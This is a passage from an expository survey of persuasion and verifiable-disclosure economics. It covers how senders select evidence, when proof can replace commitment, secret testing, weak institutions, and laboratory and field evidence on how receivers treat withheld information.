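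The sender may do better by not showing every fact, because a fact can rule out possibilities that favour the claim as well as possibilities against it. Suppose 40 of 105 equally likely possibilities favour the claim, and the sender has three facts. Fact 1 rules out 20 possibilities against the claim and two in favour. Fact 2 rules out ten against and one in favour. Fact 3 rules out another two in favour and 20 against, but fact 1 or fact 2 also rules out each of those 20.

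| Facts shown | Left in favour | Left against | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 65 | 38.1% |
| 1 | 38 | 45 | 45.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 37 | 35 | 51.4% |
| 1 and 3 | 36 | 35 | 50.7% |
| All three | 35 | 35 | 50.0% |

Facts 1 and 2 do best because together they remove everything the sender can remove from the case against the claim, without overlapping. With many facts, finding such a selection amounts to solving *exact cover*, the NP-hard problem of choosing sets that cover every item exactly once.

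The example follows a proof in Grastien's *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (2025), which corrects an error by Wojtowicz. Wojtowicz also started from exact cover but used cases in which the sender must make the receiver certain. Grastien points out that these cases are easy. Facts only remove possibilities, so if any selection of facts removes everything against the claim, showing all the facts does too. Wojtowicz's mistake was to treat sets with no item common to all of them as if no two overlapped. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no item common to all three, but each pair overlaps. Grastien's proof uses a level of belief below certainty and confirms Wojtowicz's conclusion.

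A persuasive selection is hard to find but easy to check. According to Wojtowicz, this may explain why people accept arguments they could have put together themselves from public information, and why law and public relations need so much skilled labour. Wojtowicz raises the question out of concern that AI will make persuasion much cheaper.

These explanations go further than the proof, which shows only that no fast method works in every case. Wojtowicz acknowledges that selecting facts is sometimes easy, for example when each fact is a separate measurement of the same quantity and the sender can pick the favourable ones. The receiver can quickly confirm that the facts she sees support the claim, but this check does not tell her what the sender left out. A sceptical receiver, like the buyer in Milgrom's model, would have to consider that too.

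### What this means for real negotiations

Hardness results describe how the worst cases behave as problems grow without limit. A negotiation with 20 documents is small enough for a computer to try every rule. Larger problems often have a structure that makes them easier. If the sender can show all his documents together, the evidence satisfies normality, and therefore foresight, so the receiver can find her best rule quickly. A committed sender who can stay silent or comment on his documents can also find his best policy quickly. The severe hardness results for senders depend on a setting closer to a rigid application form, in which the sender must submit one document and can add nothing.

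Receivers are more likely to face a hard problem in practice, because silence and comments do not help them. A short job interview is a plausible example. If 30 yes-or-no facts matter and the candidate has time to prove three, there are 4,060 ways to choose the three and about a billion combinations of facts. Even a fast method takes a long time, because its running time depends on the number of combinations. An interviewer could simplify the problem by announcing which facts she wants to see, though this might not be the best rule.

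Glazer and Rubinstein show that the receiver's best rule is always credible, but not that the two sides would ever find it. If the evidence is complicated, an interviewer's actual rule could be much worse than the best one without either side knowing.

Most negotiations have more than two possible outcomes. A receiver who chooses among several actions can pick the best one on average, but the guarantee on how well this performs weakens as the number of actions grows. Hoefer and colleagues developed more precise methods that require a yes-or-no choice, and left the general case open in 2024.

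## When proof can take the place of the informed party's commitment

In the version of the hiring example where certificate holders have no letters, an agency that can commit gets 50 applicants hired, while an agency with the same documents that cannot commit gets 30. In other cases the sender does not need to commit, because what he can prove in each state already makes it optimal for him to follow the policy he would have committed to.

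### Sorting the states into groups

Titova and Zhang work out when proof can replace commitment for a sender who knows the state, can prove any true statement about it, and ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. Every equilibrium outcome has the same two properties as in the case of the buyer with a fixed price. It is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that the sender never does worse than by revealing the state, and *obedient*, meaning that each action the receiver takes is best for her on average across the states in which she takes it. Conversely, any outcome with both properties is an equilibrium outcome if it is *deterministic*, meaning that the receiver always takes the same action in the same state.

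The argument groups the states by the action that the receiver takes in them. The sender proves which group the state belongs to and nothing more, and obedience makes the receiver willing to take that group's action. If she sees any other statement, she assumes the state is the one, among those consistent with the statement, in which she would take the lowest action. The sender then cannot gain by deviating. He cannot claim that the state is in another group, because the claim would be false, and an unexpected statement gets him no more than revealing the state would.

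The sender can therefore reach the committed payoff if one of his best committed outcomes is deterministic and incentive-compatible, and Titova and Zhang prove that he cannot reach it otherwise. A sender who knows the state sends whichever message serves him best, so if he uses two messages in the same state, they must be equally good for him. Any remaining randomness in the outcome must come from the receiver, who randomizes only when she is indifferent. She would be just as willing to break every such tie in the sender's favour, which would make him better off, so an outcome that depends on her randomizing cannot be his best committed outcome.

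The prosecutor's best policy fails this test because it convicts 3/7 of the innocent defendants and acquits the rest. Once the prosecutor knows that a defendant is innocent, he can send a message that leads to conviction or one that leads to acquittal, and he always chooses conviction. The judge expects this, so the prosecutor wins only the 30 convictions that he can prove.

### When there are enough different states

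The difficulty disappears if the states vary continuously and the receiver has two actions. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and a buyer will pay a fixed price if she expects a quality of at least 0.7. Under full disclosure, 30% of sellers make a sale. A seller who could commit would do best to group all qualities from 0.4 up. These average 0.7, so 60% of sellers would make a sale. Sellers can achieve this without commitment by proving only that the quality is at least 0.4. A seller with quality 0.9 makes the sale and has no reason to prove more, while one with quality 0.3 cannot prove that the quality is at least 0.4.

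Titova and Zhang show that proof can always replace commitment when the receiver has two actions. When no single state has a positive probability, they use a 1951 theorem by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz to replace any random policy with one that divides the states into groups and leaves every relevant average unchanged. The sender then loses nothing by having to satisfy incentive compatibility, because if the policy left out a state in which the receiver would like to say yes, adding it to the "yes" group would make both sides better off.

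With finitely many states, the sender may do worse without commitment, but not by much if each state is rare. He can put every acceptable state in the "yes" group and then add rejectable ones, starting with those that hurt the receiver least, until she would refuse any more. With commitment he would need to split at most one state. Without it he can leave that state out, and he loses at most that state's probability. Suppose the agency could prove any true statement about its five kinds of applicant. With commitment it would split the 40 who have no papers and get 70 hires. Without commitment it would leave all 40 out and get 60.

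### Letters from two employers

The agency is actually in a worse position, because it has only a few documents to show. Gieczewski and Titova find that, for any evidence structure, the states in an equilibrium fall into groups ordered from best treated to worst. The members of a group share one payoff and use evidence that nobody in a worse-treated group could produce. If the 30 certificate holders have no letters, they form the top group. The firm rejects all 30 letter holders, because they can all show the same letter and so cannot be separated.

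Now suppose the letters come from two former employers. The first employed the ten good letter holders and ten of the bad ones, and the second employed the other ten bad ones. The agency shows every letter it has. The firm is willing to hire all 20 applicants with a letter from the first employer, since half of them are good, and it rejects everyone with a letter from the second. The agency gets 50 people hired, the same number as with commitment. This result depends on how the good letter holders are split between the employers. If each had employed five good ones and ten bad ones, only a third of the applicants with either letter would be good, and the firm would reject them all.

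The prosecutor could gain from a similar accident. Suppose a witness saw the culprit in a grey coat, and all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones own such a coat. If the prosecutor proves only that the defendant owns one, the judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and convicts all 60. Because luck decides which innocent defendants own the coat, the prosecutor makes no choice that he would later want to change. Titova and Zhang prove more generally that if each state comes with a fine enough range of irrelevant labels, and the sender can prove statements about the labels, then every obedient and incentive-compatible outcome is an equilibrium outcome, deterministic or not.

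### When the sender would rather prove more

Labels cannot help if the committed policy is not incentive-compatible, which can happen when the receiver has more than two actions. An example in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* can be translated into hiring. A firm gives an applicant a senior post if the chance that he is good is at least two thirds, a junior post if it is between one third and two thirds, and nothing if it is lower. The agency gets 3 for a senior post and 2 for a junior one. Of 120 applicants, 60 are good.

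A committed agency would divide the applicants into two groups of 60, one with 40 good and 20 bad applicants and the other with 20 good and 40 bad. The firm would give the first group senior posts and the second group junior posts, so the agency would get 180 + 120 = 300. But if the agency can prove that an applicant is good, it will not leave 20 good applicants in junior posts. All 60 good applicants then get senior posts, and none remain to be grouped with bad applicants so that the firm gives them junior posts. With suitable labels, the agency can still get 30 bad applicants into senior posts along with the good ones, for a total of 270.

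Three actions do not always cause this trouble. In another example, which Titova and Zhang take from Gentzkow and Kamenica, the agency gets 3 for a senior post but only 1 for a junior one. Ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 48, and the firm requires an average of 32 for a senior post and 16 for a junior one. The agency's best policy with commitment groups abilities from 8 to 11 with those from 21 to 48. This group averages exactly 32, so its members get senior posts. Those between 11 and 21 get junior posts, and those below 8 get nothing. Nobody gets a worse post than he could get by proving his ability, so the agency can follow this policy without committing to it.

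### Senders who gain nothing by revealing the truth

Being able to prove the whole truth undermines a sender's plan to reveal less only if the receiver would reward him for revealing everything. A buyer gains nothing by proving the most he would pay, because the seller would then charge him exactly that. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders like this buyer, who never do strictly better by revealing everything than by leaving the receiver uncertain.

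Suppose the buyer's value for a good is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the seller has no costs. With no information she charges 0.5, half of all buyers buy, and the average buyer gains 0.125. Now suppose buyers can prove which range their value is in, where the ranges are 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on, halving each time. The seller's most profitable price in each range is its lowest value, so everyone buys. The average buyer's gain rises to about 0.167, and the seller's profit from 0.25 to about 0.333. A buyer with a value of 0.6 would like the price of 0.25 but cannot prove that his value is below 0.5. If he says anything unexpected, or nothing, the seller assumes the highest value consistent with his statement and charges it, so he gains nothing.

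The same threat can support many other ways of grouping the buyers. Ali and colleagues' main result is that equilibria without commitment can come as close as one likes to any pair of average payoffs that some committed disclosure policy could achieve. In the example, the buyer's average gain can be close to 0.25 or close to zero, with the seller earning no more than 0.25 in either case. The truth-leaning test that Hart and colleagues proposed narrows the range to outcomes in which everyone buys. The two sides then gain 0.5 in total, and the seller can get anything from half of that to nearly all of it.

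The result needs three assumptions:

- The sender never strictly gains by revealing everything.
- For every statement, there is a worst-case type of sender. Anyone who could make the statement would rather have the receiver know his own type than take him for that one.
- Types vary continuously, so that no single type has a positive probability, and the receiver's payoff varies continuously too.

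The proof has two steps. First, a policy that puts each type in one group is an equilibrium, because the receiver can respond to any deviation by assuming the worst-case type. Second, when types vary continuously, dividing them into enough groups can approximate any policy that assigns types to groups at random as closely as desired. For each assumption, Ali and colleagues can find a case where the conclusion fails without it.

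Ali and colleagues also apply the result to bargaining over policy. A legislature that wants as much spending as possible makes a proposal, and a president with a moderate ideal can only accept it or veto it and keep spending at zero. If he proves that his ideal is 10, the legislature proposes 20, which he likes no better than zero. With talk alone, he can at most say which of two ranges his ideal lies in, but if he can prove things about his ideal, he can come close to anything that commitment would allow. Ali and colleagues proved this although nobody had yet worked out what commitment would allow in this game.

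### A sender who runs his own tests in secret

In all of these cases the sender knows the state from the start, but a company that wants a new product adopted usually has to test it first. It can test in private, repeat a test that went badly and publish only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that even with this freedom, the company can often do as well as if it had committed to a single public test.

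Their example has equal numbers of good and bad products, say 60 of each, and a customer who adopts a product only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A company that committed to one public test would choose one that all the good products and a third of the bad ones pass, so the customer would adopt 80 products, of which 60 are good. Suppose instead that the company runs its tests in secret and the customer sees only what it shows her. The company can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that it can run another.

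In equilibrium the company uses a stricter test, which a bad product passes only one time in five. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows the customer a pass if it gets one. Of the 60 bad products, 12 pass at the first attempt and eight more pass later. Taken at face value, a pass would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. The customer knows that the company may have tried several times, so she puts the chance at 75%, which is just enough for her to adopt, and she again adopts 80 products. The company gains nothing by switching to an easier test, because she rejects any product whose result comes from a test she did not expect.

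Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender can match his committed payoff in this way if he can always run at least one test and the receiver has a *punishing action*. She must be willing to take this action under some belief, and in every state the sender must find it no better than any action in the committed outcome. If the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the action he likes least in that outcome is always a punishing action.

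When the informed party's preferences do depend on the state, the evidence he shows can mean the opposite of what it seems to. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, an adviser with exactly three tests wants his client to lean towards the truth without becoming too sure of it. He uses one test to learn the truth, then runs a weaker test twice and shows a result that matches the truth if he gets one. The client knows he selects results this way, which would make the result too convincing unless the weaker test pointed slightly the wrong way. Each result is therefore less likely when the state it indicates is true (42%) than when it is false (58%), yet a client who sees the result is right to think that state two thirds likely.

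The requirement of at least one test matters more when the receiver has only two actions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company can run no test. The customer must reject products with no result, because otherwise companies with failed tests would stay silent. She therefore also rejects good products that could not be tested, and the company can get only about 79 of the 120 products adopted, rather than 80. In general, the sender can get the committed payoff only if, in every state, the chance of having no test is no larger than the probability that the committed policy leads to the sender's least favoured outcome. For the agency with senior and junior posts, that outcome is a junior post, which a third of the good applicants and two thirds of the bad ones get. The agency can therefore reach 300 even if it has no test up to a third of the time.

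That last result depends on how the firm reacts to unexpected proof. For 20 good applicants to stay in junior posts, the firm must refuse to promote someone even after the agency has shown conclusive proof that he is good. The standard definition that Arieli and Stewart use for their main result allows this because it does not restrict beliefs after unexpected messages. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* requires the firm to accept such proof. The agency would then test its junior candidates again in secret, show the result if it was conclusively good and hide it otherwise. If the firm is unsure enough about how many tests the agency can run, the agency cannot reach 300 in any equilibrium.

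This depends on the firm's uncertainty about how many tests the agency can run. If the firm knew that the agency could run exactly three extra tests, the agency could run three worthless ones and show all the results, which would prove that it had hidden nothing. The problem also doesn't arise with yes-or-no decisions. After a favourable result the sender already has the answer he wants, and after an unfavourable one the receiver is certain that the answer should be no, so a further test cannot help the sender. Arieli and Stewart add a version of their theorem in which the receiver believes conclusive proof, and its condition for senders with constant preferences amounts to the same distinction.

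Hidden tests are a practical concern. Only about 41% of the 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due to the American authorities in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

### When the sender can stretch the evidence

Evidence can often be verified only roughly. For example, an auditor may confirm that a forecast falls within a range without confirming the exact figure. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies a sender who researches a yes-or-no question in secret and can then prove only certain claims about how likely the answer is to be yes.

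Suppose an investment has a 25% chance of being good. A client will make a small investment if she thinks the chance is at least 40%, and a large one if she thinks it is at least 80%. Her adviser gets a payoff of 1 from a small investment and 3 from a large one. If his research were public, he would design it to produce an estimate of 80% as often as possible, which is 31% of the time, and an estimate of zero otherwise.

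Now let the research be secret, and suppose he can prove only that his estimate is at least 50%. If the client took this proof to mean 80%, he would secretly do weaker research, which would reach 50% more often and allow him to show the same proof. She therefore has to read it as exactly 50%, the lowest estimate it allows, and he then has no reason to aim for anything else. His payoff depends on what he can prove:

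| What the adviser can prove | Client's estimate after good news | How often he has good news | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | – | 0 |
| The chance is at least 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| The investment is certainly good | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| The chance is at least 50%, or at least 90% | 90% | 28% | 0.83 |
| His exact estimate | 80% | 31% | 0.94 |

Escudé proves that the adviser does as well as he would with full commitment, whatever the prior and however he values higher estimates, if and only if for every estimate he has a message that he could not send if his estimate were lower. More precise proof thus works like more commitment. The client, however, learns the most when the adviser can prove only certainty, because he then has to find out the whole truth to persuade her of anything.

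A sender may also be able to alter the evidence, but only some of the time. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), the sender publicly commissions a report and, with a known probability, gets the chance to replace its conclusion with one of his choice. The receiver cannot tell whether he has replaced it.

This changes little for the prosecutor at first. Suppose his investigators resist pressure 80% of the time. Under pressure they report guilt whatever the truth is, so they falsely report 14 of the 70 innocent defendants as guilty. He can therefore commission an investigation that reports guilt for only 16 of the other 56. The judge still sees 60 reports of guilt, half of them correct, and convicts. The less often the investigators resist, the more accurate the investigation he commissions has to be. When they resist only 4/7 of the time, it must be perfectly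 accurate, because pressure alone now produces 30 false reports. If they resisted any less often, false reports would outnumber true ones, the judge would ignore every report, and the number of convictions would fall from 60 to zero.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that whenever commitment has any value to the sender, a sudden collapse of this kind occurs for some prior and some level of reliability. But such collapses almost never occur just below full reliability, so a small amount of doubt usually lowers the sender's committed payoff only slightly.

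The receiver can even benefit from a weaker institution. In the main example of "Persuasion via Weak Institutions," a government wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is more than 75% sure that it is bad, and 1 otherwise. With a fully independent central bank, the government commissions a vague report that leaves the firm either 75% or 25% sure that the economy is good, and investment averages 1.5. The firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, the government has to commission a fully accurate report. Investment then averages 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. Below two thirds, investment stays at 1 and the firm learns nothing.

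The judge gains nothing from weaker investigators. When the prosecutor reports bad news, she already knows for certain that the defendant is innocent, so he has no more bad news to reveal. The central bank's vague report, however, withholds some bad news, which the government has to release to keep the good news believable.

### When being able to prove things hurts the sender

For the employment agency, proof is plainly better than talk, since talk alone gets nobody hired. But Titova and Zhang note that in some games every equilibrium with proof is worse for the sender, on average, than every equilibrium with talk alone. The example with senior and junior posts is such a game:

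| What the agency can do | Senior posts | Junior posts | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| Prove whether an applicant is good | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| Prove statements about irrelevant labels as well | 90 | 0 | 270 |
| Commit to a policy and say anything | 60 | 60 | 300 |

When the agency can only talk, the firm thinks every applicant is equally likely to be good or bad and gives everyone a junior post. Once the agency can prove who is good, it does so, because a senior post is worth more than a junior one. The firm then knows that everyone else is bad. The agency gains 1 on each of the 60 good applicants and loses 2 on each of the bad ones. It would be better off if proof did not exist, but when proof is available, it gains by using it for each good applicant.

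Being able to obtain proof can hurt a sender. Suppose the investment in Escudé's example is equally likely to be good or bad. If the adviser can prove nothing, the client makes a small investment and he gets 2. If he becomes able to prove that the investment has at least a 90% chance of being good, the client expects him to look for that proof and takes a claim of ignorance as a sign that he looked and failed. So he looks, and finds it five times out of nine. The client makes a large investment when he has the proof and none when he doesn't, and his average payoff falls to 1.67. He would like to promise to do no research, but she could not tell whether he had kept the promise.

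People who buy health insurance may face the same problem with genetic tests. A 2008 American law forbids health insurers to base contracts on the results. In Ali and colleagues' analysis of a single insurer, customers who can disclose their risk may do almost as well as if they had committed to the best disclosure policy in advance. But some equilibria leave them worse off than if they could disclose nothing, so whether such a ban protects them depends on which equilibrium would arise without it.

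## What people do with evidence in experiments and markets

Most of the theory assumes that the receiver considers what the sender would have shown her if he had had better evidence. Experimenters test this by having students play the games for money. The experimenters choose the prior, the payoffs and the available messages, so they can calculate what two rational players would do and measure how far the students depart from it.

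### Whether people treat silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a simple game in which the sender could disclose or withhold what he knew. Senders disclosed only favourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing.

Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. Hiding bad news was therefore a sensible response to lenient receivers. The receivers' actions also fitted their beliefs, so their main mistake was to think too well of silent senders. These receivers had no repeated feedback, and many buyers are in the same position. Someone who buys one house, for example, finds out only once what a seller left out.

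Senders can also be vague without being silent, like Grossman's seller who says that a box holds "at least six" apples. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) let senders do this in several games and describe each game with a diagram. An arrow runs from one state to another if a sender in the first state would like the receiver to believe he is in the second. If every seller wants a high price, all the arrows point towards higher quality and never form a loop. A receiver who hears a vague statement can then assume the sender is in the state that no other sender making the statement would want to be taken for, which is six when the statement is "at least six".

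This does not work if the arrows form a loop. Suppose three kinds of applicant each suit a different post, but the first wants the second's post, the second wants the third's, and the third wants the first's. Whatever the firm assumes about a silent applicant, one of the kinds would benefit from staying silent.

In the experiment, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, and the others sent vague messages. Receivers did better in games without loops, and senders did better in games with loops. An earlier account, *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, adds that receivers in games without loops tended to be sceptical of vague messages, and increasingly so over time. People can therefore learn to read vague messages sceptically, at least when there is only one such reading.

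### Picking the best evidence from a larger pool

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies senders who may hold more evidence than they can show, using an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and in a yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender sees the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and may show the receiver one ball in some versions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red. The receiver earns more for a more accurate estimate, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

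The versions also differ in how many balls the sender can choose from, and the receiver always knows this number. If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 45/55, or 82%. If he has 50 balls and every sender shows his best one, the chance after seeing an A stays at about 50%, because 99.5% of senders with a yellow urn also have at least one A.

Receivers understood this only in part. On seeing an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had one ball and at 64% when he had 50, which was still too high. The next table covers the last 15 of the 30 rounds. It measures how much the receiver learned by the correlation between the urn's colour and her estimate, which is 0 if she learns nothing and 1 if she learns everything. The middle column gives the correlation an ideal receiver would have achieved if she had known how senders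 actually behaved.

| Balls the sender may show | Predicted | Available from senders | Achieved by receivers | Average estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 7 points |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 12 points |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10 points |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5 points |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5 points |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12 points |

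The theory predicts that a receiver learns more when the sender picks three balls to show from ten than when the sender has only three. With ten balls, about 90% of senders with a red urn can show three As, compared with 7% of those with a yellow one. With 50 balls, 89% of senders with a yellow urn can also show three As, so doing so hardly distinguishes the urns. The information senders provided roughly followed this pattern, but receivers made little use of the improvement from three balls to ten.

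Senders with only one ball showed it 66% of the time; it would have been 78% if they had hidden only Ds. Senders with ten or 50 balls to choose from used at least 95% of the space they had, and most filled it with their best balls.

In most versions, senders revealed more information than the theory predicts, especially when they had 50 balls. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority they call *deception-averse*. These senders show their best balls when the urn is red, but when it is yellow they hold those balls back and often show their worst ones. In the version with three balls out of 50, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the 71% who played roughly as predicted. Senders could not lie, so this group's reluctance must be about misleading people with true evidence.

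This also helps to reconcile two older sets of results. Senders typically reveal more than theory predicts in cheap-talk experiments and less in disclosure experiments. In most disclosure experiments, theory predicts full disclosure, so senders can only err by revealing too little. In Farina and colleagues' game, senders could reveal too much or too little, and both occurred.

### What commitment does in the laboratory

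Theory predicts that a committed sender will reveal more than an uncommitted one if he can lie, and less if he can withhold evidence but not lie. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested both predictions with 384 students. In their experiment, the computer draws a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins $2 if she guesses its colour correctly, and the sender wins $2 if she guesses red.

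The sender announces a plan for how often he will send each of three messages, "red", "blue" or nothing, for each colour of ball. He then learns the ball's colour and can secretly revise his plan for that colour. The computer uses the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, which both players know, and otherwise uses the revised plan. In half of the treatments the sender can send any message, and in the others he cannot call a blue ball red or a red ball blue.

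If the announced plan always applies, this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. A sender who can say anything does best to report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender who cannot lie does best to stay silent in those same cases and report the other blue balls as blue. The receiver guesses red two thirds of the time under either plan, and the correlation between the ball's colour and her guess is 0.5.

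If the sender's plan applies only 20% of the time, a sender who can lie will say "red" so often that the receiver ignores him, and the correlation between the ball's color and her guess should be 0. A sender who can prove that a ball is red will do so, the receiver will infer that any other ball is not red, and the correlation should be 1. More commitment should therefore raise the correlation from 0 to 0.5 when senders can lie and lower it from 1 to 0.5 when they can prove that a ball is red. As predicted, with more commitment senders provided more information in the first case and less in the second.

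In the treatments with 80% commitment, Fréchette and colleagues could observe the same senders with and without commitment. The figures measure how much an ideal receiver could learn from each plan alone. The predictions are based on the equilibrium plans.

| Sender's plan | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Can say anything, announced plan | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Can say anything, after learning the colour | 0 | 0.02 |
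| Can only withhold, announced plan | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Can only withhold, after learning the colour | 1 | 0.99 |

Once senders knew the colour, they did almost exactly what the theory predicts. Their announced plans were further from the theory. Senders who could lie revealed too little in their plans, while those who could not lie revealed too much. The same gap appeared under full commitment, where the rules about lying should make no difference.

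Fréchette and colleagues attribute the gap to *commitment blindness*: some senders announce the plan that would be best if it did not bind them. When they can lie, this means always saying "red", which persuades nobody. When they cannot, it means showing every red ball, which loses the advantage of an ambiguous silence. A dislike of lying would not account for the data, because it would make senders reveal more, not less, when they can lie. Fréchette and colleagues' simulations of a statistical model that included commitment-blind senders reproduced a considerable part of the gap.

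A receiver facing a committed sender may therefore gain more from a ban on lying than the theory implies. But she benefits because some senders fail to exploit their commitment, and more experienced senders might not make that mistake.

### Whether receivers find the best rule without announcing it

The receiver's best yes-or-no rule is credible, but people may still not find it. In Burdea and colleagues' card game, the receiver sees one of two cards and wants their total to be at least 11. Her best rule is to accept if the card she sees is 7 or higher, but the game also has equilibria that are worse for her, including one in which she accepts a 6.

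The experiment involved 192 people at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds with changing partners. Receivers could not commit to a rule, so the experiment tests whether people reach the best outcome without commitment. In half of the sessions, the sender made a claim about both cards and then chose which one to reveal. In the other half, the receiver chose.

When the senders chose which card to reveal, they revealed the higher one 96% of the time. They usually told the truth about good hands but admitted to a bad hand only about 20% of the time. Most senders with one high card and a bad hand inflated the value of the lower card.

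Receivers almost always accepted an 8 or a 9, and accepted a 7 about two thirds of the time. They also accepted more than 40% of 6s. A hand whose higher card is a 6 is good in only three cases out of 11, so accepting 6s lowered their earnings. Their choices were close to the best rule but earned them less than it would have.

Receivers who chose the card themselves checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, so they saw the weaker card more often. When the sender said his hand was good, they caught a false claim 30% of the time, and they rejected nearly all the hands where they caught one. Their earnings did not differ significantly from those of receivers who left the choice to the sender, which fits the theoretical result that the best possible payoff is the same either way.

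Burdea and colleagues also calculated which rule would have earned the receiver the most, given how senders actually behaved. In both versions, it was one of the theoretically best rules, specifically one that also considers what the sender says. This rule is hard for a dishonest sender to exploit, and it lets the receiver reject senders who admit having a bad hand.

### Labels, grades and report cards

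Field studies have real buyers and real stakes, but researchers cannot observe what the buyers believed. Mathios (2000) studied the American salad dressing market, where a law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before that, low-fat dressings carried labels, but most higher-fat ones did not. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share.

If unravelling had been complete, only the fattiest dressings would have gone without a label, and shoppers, knowing this, would have learned nothing about them from the new labels. The drop in sales of these dressings suggests that shoppers had thought better of unlabelled bottles than they should have, but it does not show why. Some shoppers may not have thought about fat until the law drew attention to it. Others may like a fatty dressing, in which case not every maker wants to seem low in fat.

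Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene. Customers evidently had learned less from a restaurant's silence than they did from the cards. But the cards also reduced an inspection to a single letter that was easy to read from the street, and restaurants responded by becoming cleaner, so the study is better evidence about the value of simple public grades than about how people interpret silence. Farina and colleagues cite the study as a case of excessive concealment.

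Outside the laboratory, mutual fund companies also select what they show, advertising the funds that have performed better (Koehler and Mercer 2009). Requiring a company to publish some results does not help much if the company can still choose which ones. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, such a rule would have had almost no effect on senders with 10 or 50 balls, because they already showed as many as they could.

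Farina and colleagues simulated a rule requiring senders with a single ball to show it. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted each ball as they had before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule led them to interpret it correctly on average. The gain is small because the rule also stops deception-averse senders from hiding a good ball drawn from a yellow urn, and their hiding it had been a useful warning to receivers.

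Compulsory disclosure can also change the outcomes it reports. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that report cards for heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients got worse.

Farina and colleagues suggest two other remedies for selection. The first is to ask for particular facts, as when a recruiter specifies which parts of a candidate's experience to describe. This gives the sender less to choose from, but it can also remove information, as comparing three balls with ten shows. The second is to ask for more facts. In theory this always helps the receiver, and with ten balls it helped a lot. With 50 balls it did not help. Receivers achieved a correlation of 0.15 when they could see three balls and 0.23 when they could see one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

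### Why receivers remain too trusting

In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers' estimates were too high when the sender showed nothing, by 10 points when the sender had one ball and 15 when the sender had three. Receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had, so they could not have thought the sender had nothing to show, which is a possible reason for silence in Dye's model of managers and forecasts. Poor arithmetic does not explain the errors well either. When receivers saw everything the sender had, their estimates were about five points too high with one ball and three points too low with three, and the latter error was not significant.

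So receivers mostly make mistakes when they have to reason about the sender's choices. Farina and colleagues can reproduce the pattern by assuming that a fixed share of receivers take evidence at face value, ignoring both what the sender left out and how he selected what he showed. The beliefs that receivers reported to Jin and colleagues support the same explanation, since those beliefs were too generous and receivers acted sensibly on them.

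Feedback probably helps less than Jin and colleagues' result might suggest. After every round, Farina and colleagues told both players the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had held. In many versions receivers became more sceptical over time, but they were still too optimistic in the second half of the session. Fifteen rounds of complete feedback did not remove the error, and most house buyers and employers get far less feedback than that.

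Senders can exploit naive receivers by making evidence complicated. In a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make the report. They often chose complicated reports, which benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes. Fréchette and colleagues note that de Clippel and Rozen found similar obfuscation among senders who could commit.

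In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to reveal than when they had one. They expected a receiver who saw only one of the two to be especially suspicious about the other, but receivers were no more suspicious than in the one-attribute case. Senders in Jin and colleagues' simpler game judged their receivers correctly. Voluntary disclosure therefore does not by itself show that buyers are sceptical, because senders may disclose when they merely expect scepticism.

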